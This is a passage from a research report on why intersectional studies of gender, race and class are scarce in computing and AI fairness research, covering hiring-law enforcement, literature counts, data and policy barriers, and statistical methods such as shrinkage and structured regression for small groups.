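### Compliance and enforcement

Few employers have published an audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, though over 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software.

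These numbers do not give a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. It applies only to jobs and employment agencies linked to New York City, and only to some tools. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that a tool counts if its output is the only or most important factor in the decision, or if it can override other factors, including a human decision. Employers judge for themselves whether their software meets that definition, so a company that has published nothing may be breaking the law, or it may have decided that its recruiters give the software too little weight for the law to apply.

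In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to the comptroller's press release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants often don't know that AI is being used either, so they have little reason to complain. The department agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,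 NYC Promises Improvements*.

Applicants can also sue under ordinary discrimination law. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large supplier of screening software, must face class-action claims. According to Gao and colleagues, the plaintiffs allege discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers, groups each defined by a single attribute.

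## How scarce are intersectional studies?

Studies that cover more than one attribute are a minority wherever researchers have counted them, and studies that cover gender, race and class together are very rare. At the leading conference on human-computer interaction, about one in six papers on identity covered more than one of gender, race and class. Among widely cited papers on fairness algorithms, about one in four reported results for more than one attribute. No count covers computing as a whole, and several of the existing counts measure how often researchers use the word "intersectionality" rather than how often they compare groups defined by more than one attribute.

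### Counts that include single-axis studies

Schlesinger, Edwards and Grinter (2017) made the most useful count in *Intersectional HCI*, because they also included single-axis papers. They searched the about 14,000 publications from CHI, the human-computer interaction conference, from 1982 to 2016 for more than 50 keywords, such as "women", "Hispanic", "homeless" and "poverty". After they removed posters and false matches, such as papers on "race conditions" (a type of software fault), 140 papers remained. They read each one and recorded whether it analyzed gender, race or class.

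They published a total for each attribute and each combination, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction.

| Attributes analyzed | Papers |
|---|---|
| Gender only | 79 |
| Class only | 23 |
| Race only | 4 |
| Gender and class | 11 |
| Gender and race | 5 |
| Race and class | 5 |
| Gender, race and class | 3 |
| None of the three | 10 |

There were 106 single-axis CHI papers and 24 that covered more than one attribute. Of the 17 papers that analyzed race, 13 also analyzed gender or class, but only 19 of the 98 that analyzed gender also analyzed race or class.

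Even the count of 24 overstates how many papers compare combined groups, because a paper qualified if it dealt with two attributes separately. Of the three papers on gender, race and class, one reported its results for gender and race separately, one described a job-training program for young Black men with low incomes, and one portrayed homeless young people in Seattle one by one. The last two are close to what McCall called intracategorical research. Judging by these descriptions, none of the three compared, for example, poor Black women with poor Black men.

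The result also depends on the denominator. In this count, three of the 140 papers on identity (2%) reported gender, race and class. Those three would be 0.02% of everything in the CHI database, although many of those publications were posters or had no human participants. *Who participates in computer science education studies?* (van der Meulen, Hermans and colleagues, 2021) cites the 2% as a share of papers in human-computer interaction, rather than of papers on identity.

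In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) made a similar count for fairness algorithms, which aim to make software treat groups more equally. They searched nine conferences for papers on fairness or bias, kept the 58 with at least 75 citations, and narrowed these to the 26 that proposed an algorithm. Ten of these algorithms could handle only two groups, such as white and non-white people. Of the other 16 papers, seven reported results for more than one attribute.

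That is 27% of the 26 papers, but the figure probably describes the field's early years better than its recent work, since a paper needs time to collect 75 citations. It is also unclear whether all seven papers examined combinations of attributes or whether some gave separate results for gender and race.

More recent research on language models seems to have the same gap. According to *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), most earlier studies that used test questions to look for social bias examined one attribute at a time. The two audits of newer hiring models described in the previous section also examined attributes separately.

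### Searching for the word

For their master's thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, *Intersectionality in Computer Science*, Hansen and Husnes (2023) searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and found 244 computer science papers with "intersectionality" in the title, abstract or keywords. Filtering by language, date and keywords left 195, all published since 2018. They cut these to 74 by reading titles and abstracts, then to 15 after closer screening, and added one more that they found by following references.

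A few first authors wrote half of those 16 studies. Rankin or Thomas, whose interviews with Black women appear in an earlier section, was the first author of four, and two other researchers were first authors of two each. Thirteen studies used American data. Twelve covered gender and race, two covered gender and class, and two Irish studies compared students by gender and by whether they considered themselves part of a minority.

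A shorter version of the review, *Intersectionality in Computer Science* (2023), concludes that research explicitly connected to the concept is still scarce. That is a fair reading of its results, but the number of studies that combine attributes must be higher than 16. Hansen and Husnes looked for empirical studies of higher education or the profession, which leaves out Kemp and colleagues' study of English schools. Blaney and Stout's study of first-generation women in introductory courses appeared in 2017, a year too early to qualify.

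A search for the word "intersectionality" also misses researchers who use other terms. Wang and colleagues point out that perhaps the two best-known works on fairness for groups defined by more than one attribute never mention intersectionality. One of them uses the term "fairness gerrymandering" for hidden unfairness to such groups.

Takaoka, Cutrupi and Jaccheri (2025), in *Intersectional Software Engineering as a Field*, searched two major databases for "intersectionality" together with "software engineering" and got 12 results. They decided that many studies were intersectional without using the term, so they based their review on a search for words about women and gender. That search returned 1,532 papers, of which they kept 140.

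But their selection rules don't require a paper to consider any attribute besides gender. They call their approach "gender-forward", meaning that a study starts from gender and may then look at other inequalities. Their examples include a study of risk analysis that considers race, nationality and age as well as gender, and a study of male software engineers' attitudes. The 140 papers therefore probably include many single-axis studies, while the 12 search results probably leave out some intersectional ones.

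Papers that use the word "intersectionality" may not examine how categories such as gender and race combine. *A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines* (2025) reviewed 23 papers on machine learning and found that some explicitly cited Crenshaw, while others referred to the idea only in general terms. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023) found that many papers on AI fairness used a narrow, easily applied definition, so a reviewer with a broader one might not count some of them as intersectional.

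*Intersectional Gender Dynamics in Junior Scientific Research in Computing* (Marques, Salgado and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Amaral and Oliveira, which similarly found that, in Brazil, computing publications often cited intersectionality but rarely applied it in their methods. The 2026 study is itself a borderline case. It surveyed 45 girls in a national computing project about their race, family income, region and access to technology, and describes its analysis as intersectional, but its statistical tests relate one attribute at a time to outcomes such as laptop use. The tests show that access varied with income and region, but not whether income affected access differently for Black and white girls.

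### Searching for the groups

Searching for particular groups avoids some of these problems. Slater-Taylor (2024), in *The Intersectional Divide*, reviewed research on Black women and girls in AI by searching the ACM Digital Library, a large collection of computing publications. The 56 queries paired terms for AI with terms such as "Black women", "women of color" and "diversity". They returned 906 different articles, and the review included 157. Of these, 39 focused on Black women or girls. The other 118 treated them as data points in a larger study or did not mention them, although the selection rules should have excluded papers that didn't.

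The 39 are not a count of intersectional comparisons. Some of the 118 may be closer to such comparisons, because a study that compares Black women with Black men, white women and white men necessarily treats each group as part of a larger study. *Gender Shades* included darker-skinned women as one of four groups, so a count like this could easily place it among the 118.

Rodrigues, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Interseccionalidade e Tecnologia*, looked for studies that covered gender, race and social class together. They searched Google Scholar and two Brazilian sources for the Portuguese words for woman, gender, race, social class and technology, limiting the search to Portuguese-language work about Brazil from 2020 to 2024. They excluded studies of women in technology that left out race and class. They found 41 works, read 11 in full and kept eight.

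The reviewers scored each of those eight works from 0 to 2 on how it dealt with intersectionality. Three got full marks, but two got only 0.5 and barely qualify. The language limit also excludes Brazilian research published in English, such as the survey by Marques and colleagues. But that survey reports that an earlier count, by Lima and colleagues, found almost no quantitative intersectional studies in Brazilian research on computing education, which suggests that a wider search would not have found many more of them.

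The table lists the six counts. It gives percentages for only the first two, because those researchers started from a body of work that included single-axis studies. In the other four, the starting number depends mainly on how broadly the reviewers searched.

| Review | Starting point | Qualified | What a work needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlesinger and colleagues | 140 CHI papers on identity | 24 (17%) | Analyzed at least two of gender, race and class |
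| Wang and colleagues | 26 widely cited papers on fairness algorithms | 7 (27%) | Reported results for more than one attribute |
| Hansen and Husnes | 195 recent computer science papers with the word "intersectionality" | 16 | Empirical study of higher education or the profession |
| Takaoka and colleagues | 1,532 papers, mostly found with words for women and gender | 140 | Empirical study that starts from gender |
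| Slater-Taylor | 157 works on AI, race and gender | 39 | Focused on Black women or girls |
| Rodrigues and colleagues | 41 Portuguese-language works | 8 | Dealt with gender, race and class in Brazilian technology |

### How often papers report race and class

Another way to estimate the scarcity is to count the papers that contain the information an intersectional analysis needs. A study that does not record students' race, for example, cannot compare Black women with white women.

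*A Decade of Demographics in Computing Education Research* (Oleson, Xie and colleagues, 2022) examined a random sample of 510 papers with human participants, published between 2012 and 2021. Van der Meulen and colleagues examined 143 studies of schoolchildren from 2014 to 2018. The table shows how many reported each attribute for at least some participants, and includes the CHI papers for comparison.

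| | Computing education (510 papers) | Schoolchildren only (143 studies) | CHI papers on identity (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 46% | 64% | 85% |
| Race or ethnicity | 19% | 32% | 21% |
| Social class | 5% | 20% | 34% |

In computing education, at most 95 of the 510 papers could have compared groups by gender and race. The actual number is probably much lower, since just 118 papers used any demographic information, including age and field of study, in their analysis. Many papers also reported demographics incompletely. One described its participants as 83% Caucasian and did not give the race of the rest. Six papers gave the socioeconomic status of all participants, and another 21 gave it for some. A few more gave other information about the students' families, such as whether their parents had been to college.

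These figures are an upper limit on how many papers analysed the attributes in combination. Oleson and colleagues did not try to count such papers, because most of the papers treated demographics along a single axis. Van der Meulen and colleagues mention three studies aimed at a combined group, two about African American girls and one about American Indian boys.

### Trends and the rarest combination

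The number of intersectional studies is probably rising. Of the 16 studies that Hansen and Husnes found, four came from 2018 and 2019 (two a year) and 12 from 2020 to 2022 (four a year), even though they searched before the end of 2022. Some of the rise could reflect the growing popularity of the word "intersectional".

It is harder to say whether the share is rising, because single-axis research has grown too. CHI published four of its 140 identity papers before 2000 and most after 2010, but Schlesinger and colleagues do not say when the 24 papers on more than one attribute appeared. In software engineering, Takaoka and colleagues counted 24 papers in 2019 and 23 in 2024, so even their broad category shows no clear growth.

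Reporting of race and class also shows no consistent trend. Van der Meulen and colleagues cite an earlier review of school-level research from 2012 to 2016, in which 45% of papers reported race and 13% reported socioeconomic status. Their own figures for 2014 to 2018 are lower for race and higher for class, perhaps only because the two reviews covered different papers.

The combination of gender, race and class is the rarest in the counts that list combinations separately. It appears in three of the 140 CHI papers and two of the 16 studies in the Norwegian review. One of those two, by Lunn and colleagues, is a doubtful case because its enrollment figures cross gender and race but not class.

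The attribute that is usually missing varies by field. At CHI it was race, with 17 papers against 42 on class, partly because many researchers there design technology for homeless people or for poor communities in developing countries. In computing education it is class, and the same seems to be true of research on language technology. *Impoverished Language Technology* (2024) searched the titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of that research, and found very little work on social class and no systematic way of measuring it. Studies there that combine class with gender or race must be even rarer.

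## Why are intersectional studies scarcer?

Small numbers are the best-documented reason. A sample large enough to compare women with men often includes only a handful of Black women, so some researchers have dropped comparisons they wanted to make. Missing data rules out many other comparisons. The evidence for the remaining explanations, such as how funders and conferences divide up the field, is mostly circumstantial. Political changes in the United States in 2025 and 2026 came too late to have caused the scarcity, but they will probably make it worse.

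### The arithmetic of small groups

Two genders, five racial groups and three social classes make 30 combined groups. Suppose a researcher surveys a random sample of 1,000 computing graduates and asks whether they plan to stay in the field. If about half of a group answers yes, the margin of error for that group, at the usual 95% confidence level, is roughly

margin of error ≈ 98 ÷ √(number of people in the group) percentage points

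The next table divides the sample in the same proportions as the Taulbee Survey, with a quarter of the Black women assumed to have had Pell Grants.

| | People in the sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | ±3 points |
| Women | 248 | ±6 points |
| Black graduates | 41 | ±15 points |
| Black women | 13 | ±27 points |
| Black women with Pell Grants | 3 | ±57 points |

The last figure means only that three people are too few to draw any conclusion from. To reduce the margin of error for Black women to 5 points, the researcher would need 384 Black women, which would require a random sample of about 30,000 graduates.

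Interactions are harder still to measure. Suppose a sample of N people splits equally into Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and their answers have a standard deviation of s. The standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each comparison, are

gender gap: 2s ÷ √N

interaction: 4s ÷ √N

To estimate the gender gap, a researcher compares one half of the sample with the other. The interaction is the difference between two gender gaps, one among Black people and one among white people. Each gap is estimated from only half the sample, which makes it about 1.4 times as uncertain, and subtracting one from the other multiplies the uncertainty by about 1.4 again, so the standard error doubles. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting a gender gap of the same size. An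 interaction half as large takes 16 times as many.

For a yes-or-no question like the one above, a researcher needs about 800 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gender gap. Detecting a 10-point interaction takes about 3,100 people, and a 5-point interaction about 12,500.

Those figures assume four groups of equal size, but the groups in computing differ in size. In the sample of 1,000 graduates, the margin of error would be about 7 points for the gender gap and 36 points for the interaction. The 13 Black women would account for more than half of the variance of the interaction estimate. To measure the interaction as precisely as the gender gap, the researcher would need 25 times as many graduates.

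Comparing more groups also increases the chance of false positives. Thirty groups make 435 pairs, and a researcher who tested every pair at the 5% level would expect about 22 significant differences even if the groups did not actually differ. Researchers usually correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each pair, which is hardest to get for the smallest groups.

Two studies provide direct evidence that these problems prevent intersectional analyses. The physics study described earlier does not include an analysis of gender together with first-generation status because its samples were too small, and Fisk and colleagues attributed the lack of earlier comparisons like theirs to small samples.

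The two recent audits of hiring models reported race and gender separately, but a shortage of Black women in the data cannot explain this, since both teams could add as many fictitious Black women candidates as they needed by writing more names.

### Missing and unpublished data

At most 95 of the 510 computing education papers that Oleson and colleagues examined reported both gender and race. This is strong evidence that missing data prevents most comparisons of combined groups, but it doesn't explain why the data is missing. Some researchers may never have asked about race. Others may have asked but not reported the answers because the groups were small, in which case group size is the underlying cause of the scarcity.

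Studies also lose some respondents with each extra question. If 90% of people answer each of three questions about gender, race and class, and skipping one is unrelated to skipping another, only 73% answer all three. People who skip such questions may differ from those who answer, so the loss can distort the results as well as shrink the sample.

Organizations often publish separate figures for gender and race that readers cannot combine. NCWIT's *Architecting an Adaptive Workforce* puts girls and women at 33% of US high school students in foundational computer science classes, and Black, Latino and Native American students at 38%. Black, Latina and Native American girls could therefore make up anywhere from 0% to 33% of the students.

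The Computing Research Association reports degrees and faculty posts by gender and race combined, but not pay. The directory of tables in its *Taulbee Report* lists salaries by rank and type of department, but not by gender or race. Readers therefore cannot find out from the report whether Black women who are professors of computing earn as much as their white colleagues.

Privacy rules create gaps of their own. Universities and statistical agencies often withhold small counts so that nobody can identify the people in them. Suppose a university hides every number below five, and one of its departments has these graduates:

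| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Other | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| All | 17 | 43 | 60 |

If the university hides only the number of Black women, a reader can recover it by subtracting the 9 Black men from the 12 Black graduates. If it also hides the number of Black men, the reader can subtract the 14 other women from the total of 17 women. To protect the three Black women, the university has to hide the counts for all four combined groups or remove some of the totals. It will usually keep the totals, which leaves a table by gender and a table by race.

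The Taulbee Survey printed counts as low as two, which shows that withholding small counts is a choice. We don't know how many intersectional studies withholding has prevented, so the evidence that it makes them scarcer is weaker than the evidence that missing answers do.

### Privacy law in the United States and Europe

American law has generally done more to encourage the collection of data on race than to prevent it. The United States has no general ban on asking adults their race for research, and for 60 years the federal government required large employers to report data on their employees' race. Privacy law therefore cannot explain much of the scarcity of intersectional studies in American research. Of the 16 intersectional studies that Hansen and Husnes found, 13 used American data.

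Legal restrictions on data about race are a more plausible explanation in the European Union. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists racial or ethnic origin among the special categories of personal data, along with health and religion. Organizations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or scientific research with legal safeguards. Sex and income are not special categories, so a European researcher can more easily compare women with men, or rich students with poor ones, than white women with Black women.

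National rules can add to the difficulty. In 2007, France's Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity could not classify people by ethnic origin or race, although they could use facts such as a person's birthplace or earlier nationality. Those facts do not identify Black people whose families have been French for generations.

The EU's 2023 directive on pay transparency also covers discrimination based on sex together with another ground, such as ethnic origin. But the same article states that this creates no duty for employers to gather data on any ground except sex, so the directive doesn't require the data needed to detect such combined discrimination.

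In its 2024 text, Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act makes an exception that allows providers of high-risk AI systems, including hiring software, to process special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data and delete the data after correcting the bias. The exception removes a legal obstacle, but a company that never asked applicants about their ethnicity would still have to obtain that information.

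In Britain, strict privacy rules coexist with detailed analysis. British law also treats ethnicity as sensitive, but it specifically allows for equality monitoring, and Kemp and colleagues used English school records to compare girls and boys by ethnicity and poverty together.

### Tools built for two groups

Many researchers who test software for unfairness use free tools and standard data sets, whose design affects what they study. Wang and colleagues point out that IBM's AI Fairness 360, a widely used toolkit, divides people into white and non-white. This groups Black and Asian people together, although their experiences in computing are very different, before anyone has considered gender.

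The limits of the software are easy to get around in principle. A researcher can combine race and gender into one attribute with four values, such as "Black female" and "white male", and give that to any program that accepts more than two groups. The Adult Income data set, which Wang and colleagues think the field relies on too heavily, includes both race and sex.

Of the 26 papers in their review, 19 did not report results for more than one attribute. Ten of those 19 proposed algorithms limited to two groups, so the tool may have been the obstacle. The other nine had algorithms that could handle more than two. Tools may therefore explain about half of the gap in this small set of older papers.

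Even software written for combined groups can give too little weight to the smallest ones. Wang and colleagues describe two methods that multiply the unfairness toward each group by the group's share of the data. An error rate that is 20 points too high for 1% of the data then counts as 0.2, while one that is 1 point too high for half of the data counts as 0.5, so the program would prioritize reducing the second.

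### Separate programs for women and for minorities

Funders and professional groups in computing often organize their work around one attribute. Women in Machine Learning has run a workshop since 2006, and Black in AI since 2017. The US National Science Foundation awarded $48 million in one round to alliances meant to broaden participation in computing. One of them, the Computing Alliance of Hispanic-Serving Institutions, aims to help more Hispanic and other underrepresented students complete doctorates, according to the Computing Research Association.

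A Black woman can take part in programs for women and in programs for racial minorities, but an evaluation of either kind may not include the other groups needed for a comparison. The STARS Computing Corps was an exception because it had a mix of students.

The best-known criticism of this division is *Discriminating Systems* (2019), a report from the AI Now Institute, then at New York University. Sarah Myers West, Meredith Whittaker and Kate Crawford argued that the focus on "women in tech" was too narrow and likely to favor white women over others. They wanted companies and researchers to look at how race, gender and other identities combine.

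Figures on senior managers in all industries partly fit that argument. Olson and Savage (2026) report in *Federal civil rights agency moves to stop requiring demographic data collection* that women held 34.5% of executive and senior manager jobs at large American employers in 2023, up from 29.2% a decade earlier. White and Asian women gained fastest, and by 2023 their share of these jobs matched their share of the workforce. Black and Hispanic women still held a far smaller share of these jobs than their share of the workforce.

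But these figures do not show that programs for women caused the difference. In the records that Lunn and colleagues analyzed, white women's share of computing students fell by more than half over three decades. Even if programs for women were designed around white women, they did not prevent that decline.

A related explanation is that few people do this research. Half of the 16 studies in the Norwegian review share a few first authors. Some studies, such as *Gender Shades*, began with their authors' own experience. If many such studies depend on women of color, having few of them as professors would limit the number of studies. This is plausible, but a proper test would compare the research topics of people from different groups at the same career stage.

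Courts and legislatures reinforce the division. Crenshaw's article began with a judge who would consider race or sex but not both together. In 2010 the British Parliament passed a provision that would have let people sue for discrimination based on a combination of two characteristics, but successive governments did not bring it into force for well over a decade.

### Publishing and theory

Academic journals and conferences may also discourage these studies, because results for small groups are uncertain and editors tend to prefer clear findings. This preference can distort the published results too. If the true interaction in the survey of 1,000 graduates is 10 points, then with a margin of error of 36 points, an estimate can only be significant if it is more than three times too large. Researchers would either fail to find the interaction or greatly exaggerate it, and journals would be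 more likely to publish an exaggerated estimate.

Social theory is also difficult to combine with computing. A programmer needs a fixed list of groups, but some theorists of intersectionality distrust all such lists. Wang and colleagues note that researchers often study intersectionality through qualitative methods, because statistics treat each group as if its members were alike. They also regret that the two well-known technical papers that avoid the word "intersectionality" did not draw on the history and literature behind it. Those papers still made technical progress, which suggests that researchers can compare combined groups without settling the theory first.

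Several reviews of the field found papers that mention intersectionality but do little with it, which is consistent with this explanation. But researchers who had too few participants could also write such papers. Separating the causes would require comparing rejected papers with accepted ones, or asking researchers which analyses they considered and dropped. Without such evidence, publishing incentives remain the most speculative of the explanations.

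### Research grants after April 2025

On April 18, 2025, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that it would no longer prioritize research on participation "limited to subgroups of people based on protected class or characteristics", which include race and sex (NSF, *Updates on Priorities*, 2025). The agency wanted its efforts to create opportunities for all Americans without favoring some groups over others. It also began canceling existing grants, including those on diversity, equity and inclusion. In the following week it canceled more than 1,000, according to a union list that the American Institute of Physics (AIP) obtained.

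By May 21, NSF had terminated 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* (2025). Its education directorate, which funds much of the research on who studies science and computing, lost 839 grants worth $888 million. The directorate's Equity for Excellence in STEM division went from 902 active grants to 461, according to The Hechinger Report (2025), an education news outlet. Plans to close the division were on hold that month, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025).

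These totals cover all of science, so they overstate the loss to research on computing. Nearly 200 of the grants, for example, were cut in a general cancellation of awards to Harvard University. It is unknown how many of the 1,752 would have produced an intersectional comparison. The agency also reinstated 114 awards after a federal court in California ordered it in June to restore certain grants to University of California researchers.

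The policy's wording is most restrictive for studies of a single combined group. An interview study of Black women in computing, like the one by Rankin and Thomas, covers only one subgroup. A survey that compares Black women with Black men, white women and white men includes men and women of both races, so it might have a better chance of funding. The agency also said it would still fund research on protected characteristics if they are intrinsic to the research question and the research is not about broadening participation in science. A test of face recognition on different groups could therefore still qualify.

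The agency treats social class differently from race and gender because class is not a protected characteristic. Investigators may aim outreach at people of a particular socioeconomic status, provided this does not indirectly favor or exclude a protected group. A project could therefore aim recruitment at low-income students, but not specifically at low-income Black women.

NSF has also marked the call for proposals for its *Broadening Participation in Computing Alliance Program (BPC-A)* as archived. This is weaker evidence of a policy change, since agencies also archive calls that have expired.

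### Company reports and federal workforce data

Google, Meta and other technology companies began publishing figures on their staff in 2014, after the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson pressed them to hire more women and people of color. In 2025 Google and Microsoft skipped their diversity reports, while Amazon, Apple and Nvidia still published theirs, according to HR Brew's *Some tech companies abandon diversity reports as they go mum on DEI* (2025). Microsoft told ESG Dive (2025) that it would use stories and videos instead, which it considered "more dynamic and accessible". Stories about individual careers cannot show how many Black women the company employs or promotes.

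Companies outside technology also disclosed less about their workforces. Fortune (2025) reported that the share of US public companies disclosing how many of their employees were women had fallen by 14%, and the share disclosing how many of their managers were women had fallen by 16%.

A federal form called the EEO-1 was often the more useful document for studying combined groups. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had required larger companies to file reports of this kind every year since 1966. The form counts employees by race and sex together in each of 10 job categories, so it separates Black women in management from Black women in clerical work. The commission may publish only industry totals, but many of the largest companies had begun to release their own forms. Olson and Savage report that 24 companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American firms, stopped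 doing so in 2025, while 60 continued.

In July 2026 the commission proposed to end the requirement. On December 8 it voted 2–1 to do so, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The forms had covered more than 50 million employees at about 73,000 employers. The most recent public figures are for 2023, because the commission had collected the 2024 data but not released it by July.

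The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports encourage employers to discriminate. She told NPR that some companies had used the data to set diversity targets and paid managers to meet them, which could lead to illegal decisions against white people and men. The EEOC (2026) put the cost to employers at almost $275 million a year when it announced the proposal, and objected to requiring reports from companies that nobody had accused of discrimination. The agency can still demand records when it investigates a complaint.

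Kalpana Kotagal, the commissioner who voted against the change, replied that discrimination would become harder to prove. Investigators had often used the forms to decide where to look. Complaints are less useful for this, because a worker who is passed over for promotion seldom knows how the company treated everyone else in her group.

The loss is serious for researchers but not total. The Census Bureau still asks households about race, sex and occupation, so researchers can still estimate how many Black women work in computing nationally. Employers will probably keep their own records too, because they may need them to defend themselves against lawsuits. But household surveys cannot show how particular companies differ, and outsiders will see a company's records only if it publishes them or a court orders it to.

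### When a single-axis study is the better choice

A study of one attribute can be a sensible first step, and with a small sample it may give a more accurate estimate even for a group defined by more than one attribute. In the survey of 1,000 graduates, the standard error is about 3 points for all women and 14 points for Black women. The average for all women will usually be a closer estimate for Black women than the answers of the 13 Black women in the sample, unless Black women's true figure differs from that average by more than about 14 points. Reporting those 13 women's answers separately may therefore mislead more people than leaving the separate figure out.

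The choice of attribute may also depend on the study's purpose. A university that wants to know whether a scholarship for women increased their enrollment needs a figure for women, as does a company facing a claim of sex discrimination. If the gaps for gender and race simply add up, as they sometimes do, two single-axis studies that use the same baseline provide most of what a planner needs.

The argument for studying one axis first is weaker when researchers never go on to study several together. Researchers have compared women with men in computing for decades, and the single-axis averages have often hidden large differences within those groups. The argument is also weak where data is plentiful. A team with tens of thousands of test applications loses almost no precision on its main result by reporting four more numbers.

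### Which explanations have the best evidence?

The strongest explanation is the small size of combined groups. Smaller groups mathematically make comparisons less reliable, and researchers have given small numbers as their reason for leaving a comparison out. Missing data is a close second. Most papers in computing education did not record the data such a comparison needs, although this may partly be a consequence of small numbers. Limited tools rank third, as they have been counted directly, but only across 26 papers on fairness algorithms.

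European privacy law restricts data about race, but it has little effect on the American research that makes up most of the field. There is only circumstantial evidence that intersectional studies are scarcer because of separate programs or because of who does the research, and there is even less evidence that publishing incentives are a cause.

Official documents and news reports make the political changes better established than almost anything else on this list. But most of the studies that document the scarcity appeared before 2025, so the changes cannot have caused what those studies found. The changes do remove money and data from a field that was already short of both. Their effect on publications should become visible over the next few years, as the canceled projects fail to produce papers.

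None of these explanations shows why some researchers reported results for only one attribute at a time even though they had the data, large enough samples and suitable software. Habit is the most likely reason, and it would also be the easiest to change.

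## How can combined groups be tested when they are small, and is testing them enough?

Researchers can get usable figures for small groups by recruiting more people from them or by using statistical models that draw on information from larger groups, though both approaches have drawbacks. Computer scientists disagree about how much protection a definition of fairness should give to very small groups. Critics object that software can treat every group equally and still help oppress some of them.

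### Recruiting equal numbers

The random sample of 1,000 computing graduates in the previous section would include only 13 Black women and would estimate the interaction between gender and race to within about 36 percentage points. Recruiting 250 each of Black women, Black men, white women and white men would narrow that to about 12 points with the same total sample size.

A balanced sample doesn't match the makeup of the field, so the researcher has to weight each group by its real size to calculate an overall average. That average is less precise than one from a random sample of the same four groups, with a margin of error of about 5 points instead of 3. Recruiting enough people can also be hard. The departments in the Taulbee Survey reported 425 Black women among one year's graduates, and the researcher would need more than half of them. Recruiting at historically Black colleges would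 be quicker, but then differences between colleges could be mistaken for differences between groups.

Group sizes are easier to balance in tests of AI systems, which can use photographs or invented résumés, but each added attribute divides the groups again. Splitting the *Gender Shades* benchmark into three equal age bands would have left about 90 darker-skinned women in each.

### Multilevel models

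A researcher who cannot recruit more people can combine a small group's own answers with what the rest of the sample suggests about it. Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, explain how to do this with a multilevel model, a method that researchers have so far used mainly to study health. The model calculates an additive expectation for each combined group from the separate attributes, then adds part of the observed interaction:

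estimate = additive expectation + w × observed interaction

w = V ÷ (V + standard error²)

V, which the model estimates from the data, is the variance of the true interactions across all the groups. The weight w is close to 1 for a large group and close to 0 for a very small one.

Suppose the additive expectation is that 60% of Black women plan to stay in computing, but only 4 of the 13 in the sample (31%) say so. The standard error is 14 points. If interactions are typically about 5 points, V is 25, and

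w = 25 ÷ (25 + 14²) ≈ 0.11

estimate = 60 + 0.11 × (31 − 60) ≈ 57%

If 384 Black women had given the same answers, w would be 0.79 and the estimate would be 37%.

Statisticians call this shrinkage. It keeps a few unusual answers from being mistaken for a finding. *Intersectionality and benefit receipt* used it for that reason when sorting people into 180 groups by gender, age, migration background and education. Evans and colleagues demonstrate the effect on simulated blood-sugar readings for 33,000 people in 384 groups, some with fewer than 10 members. The group averages ranged from 23.5 to 53.8, but the model's estimates only from 34.2 to 48.1.

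But shrinkage can hide a real problem. If 31% were the true figure for Black women, an estimate of 57% would hide nearly all of the problem. The model also needs many groups. Two genders and two races produce only one interaction, which is not enough to show how large interactions usually are. Evans and colleagues warn that the method does not entirely avoid the problem of small numbers. Researchers also dispute what its results reveal about disadvantage, according to *Understanding unequal ageing*.

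### Structured regression for AI systems

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, applied a similar idea to tests of AI systems. In one example, they used samples of 5,000 patients to test software that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. One sample included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 groups defined by gender, age and race or ethnicity had fewer than 25 patients.

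Their method starts with the rate observed in each group. It then fits a regression that predicts these rates from the separate attributes, from a marker for each combined group, and from other facts such as earlier hospital visits. The regression minimizes

sum over groups of (estimate − observed rate)² ÷ standard error² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the coefficients)

Dividing by the squared standard error gives small groups less influence on the fit. The second term is a penalty on the coefficients, so a combination of attributes affects the estimates only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. When λ is zero, the method returns the observed rates unchanged, and when λ is very large, it gives every group the same estimate. The researchers chose a value in between by repeatedly fitting the model to nine-tenths of the data and checking it on the remaining tenth.

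They had records of 73,988 hospital admissions, so they could compare estimates from the samples with the rates in the full data. Structured regression came much closer to the full-data rates than the observed sample rates did, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Two older and simpler shrinkage methods did about as well, but structured regression also gives reliable confidence intervals, which were up to 20% narrower than the usual ones.

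The researchers also tested whether group differences were additive by reanalyzing recordings used to compare speech-recognition software from Google, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. The software made the most mistakes transcribing Black men, followed by Black women, white men and white women. When the researchers treated the 4,282 recordings as independent, they found a clear interaction between race and gender. But only 105 people had made the recordings, about 41 each, so one person with an unusual voice or a bad microphone could count dozens of times. When they averaged each speaker's results first, the evidence supported separate gaps for race and gender but no interaction. More recordings from the same people would not have settled whether race and gender interact.

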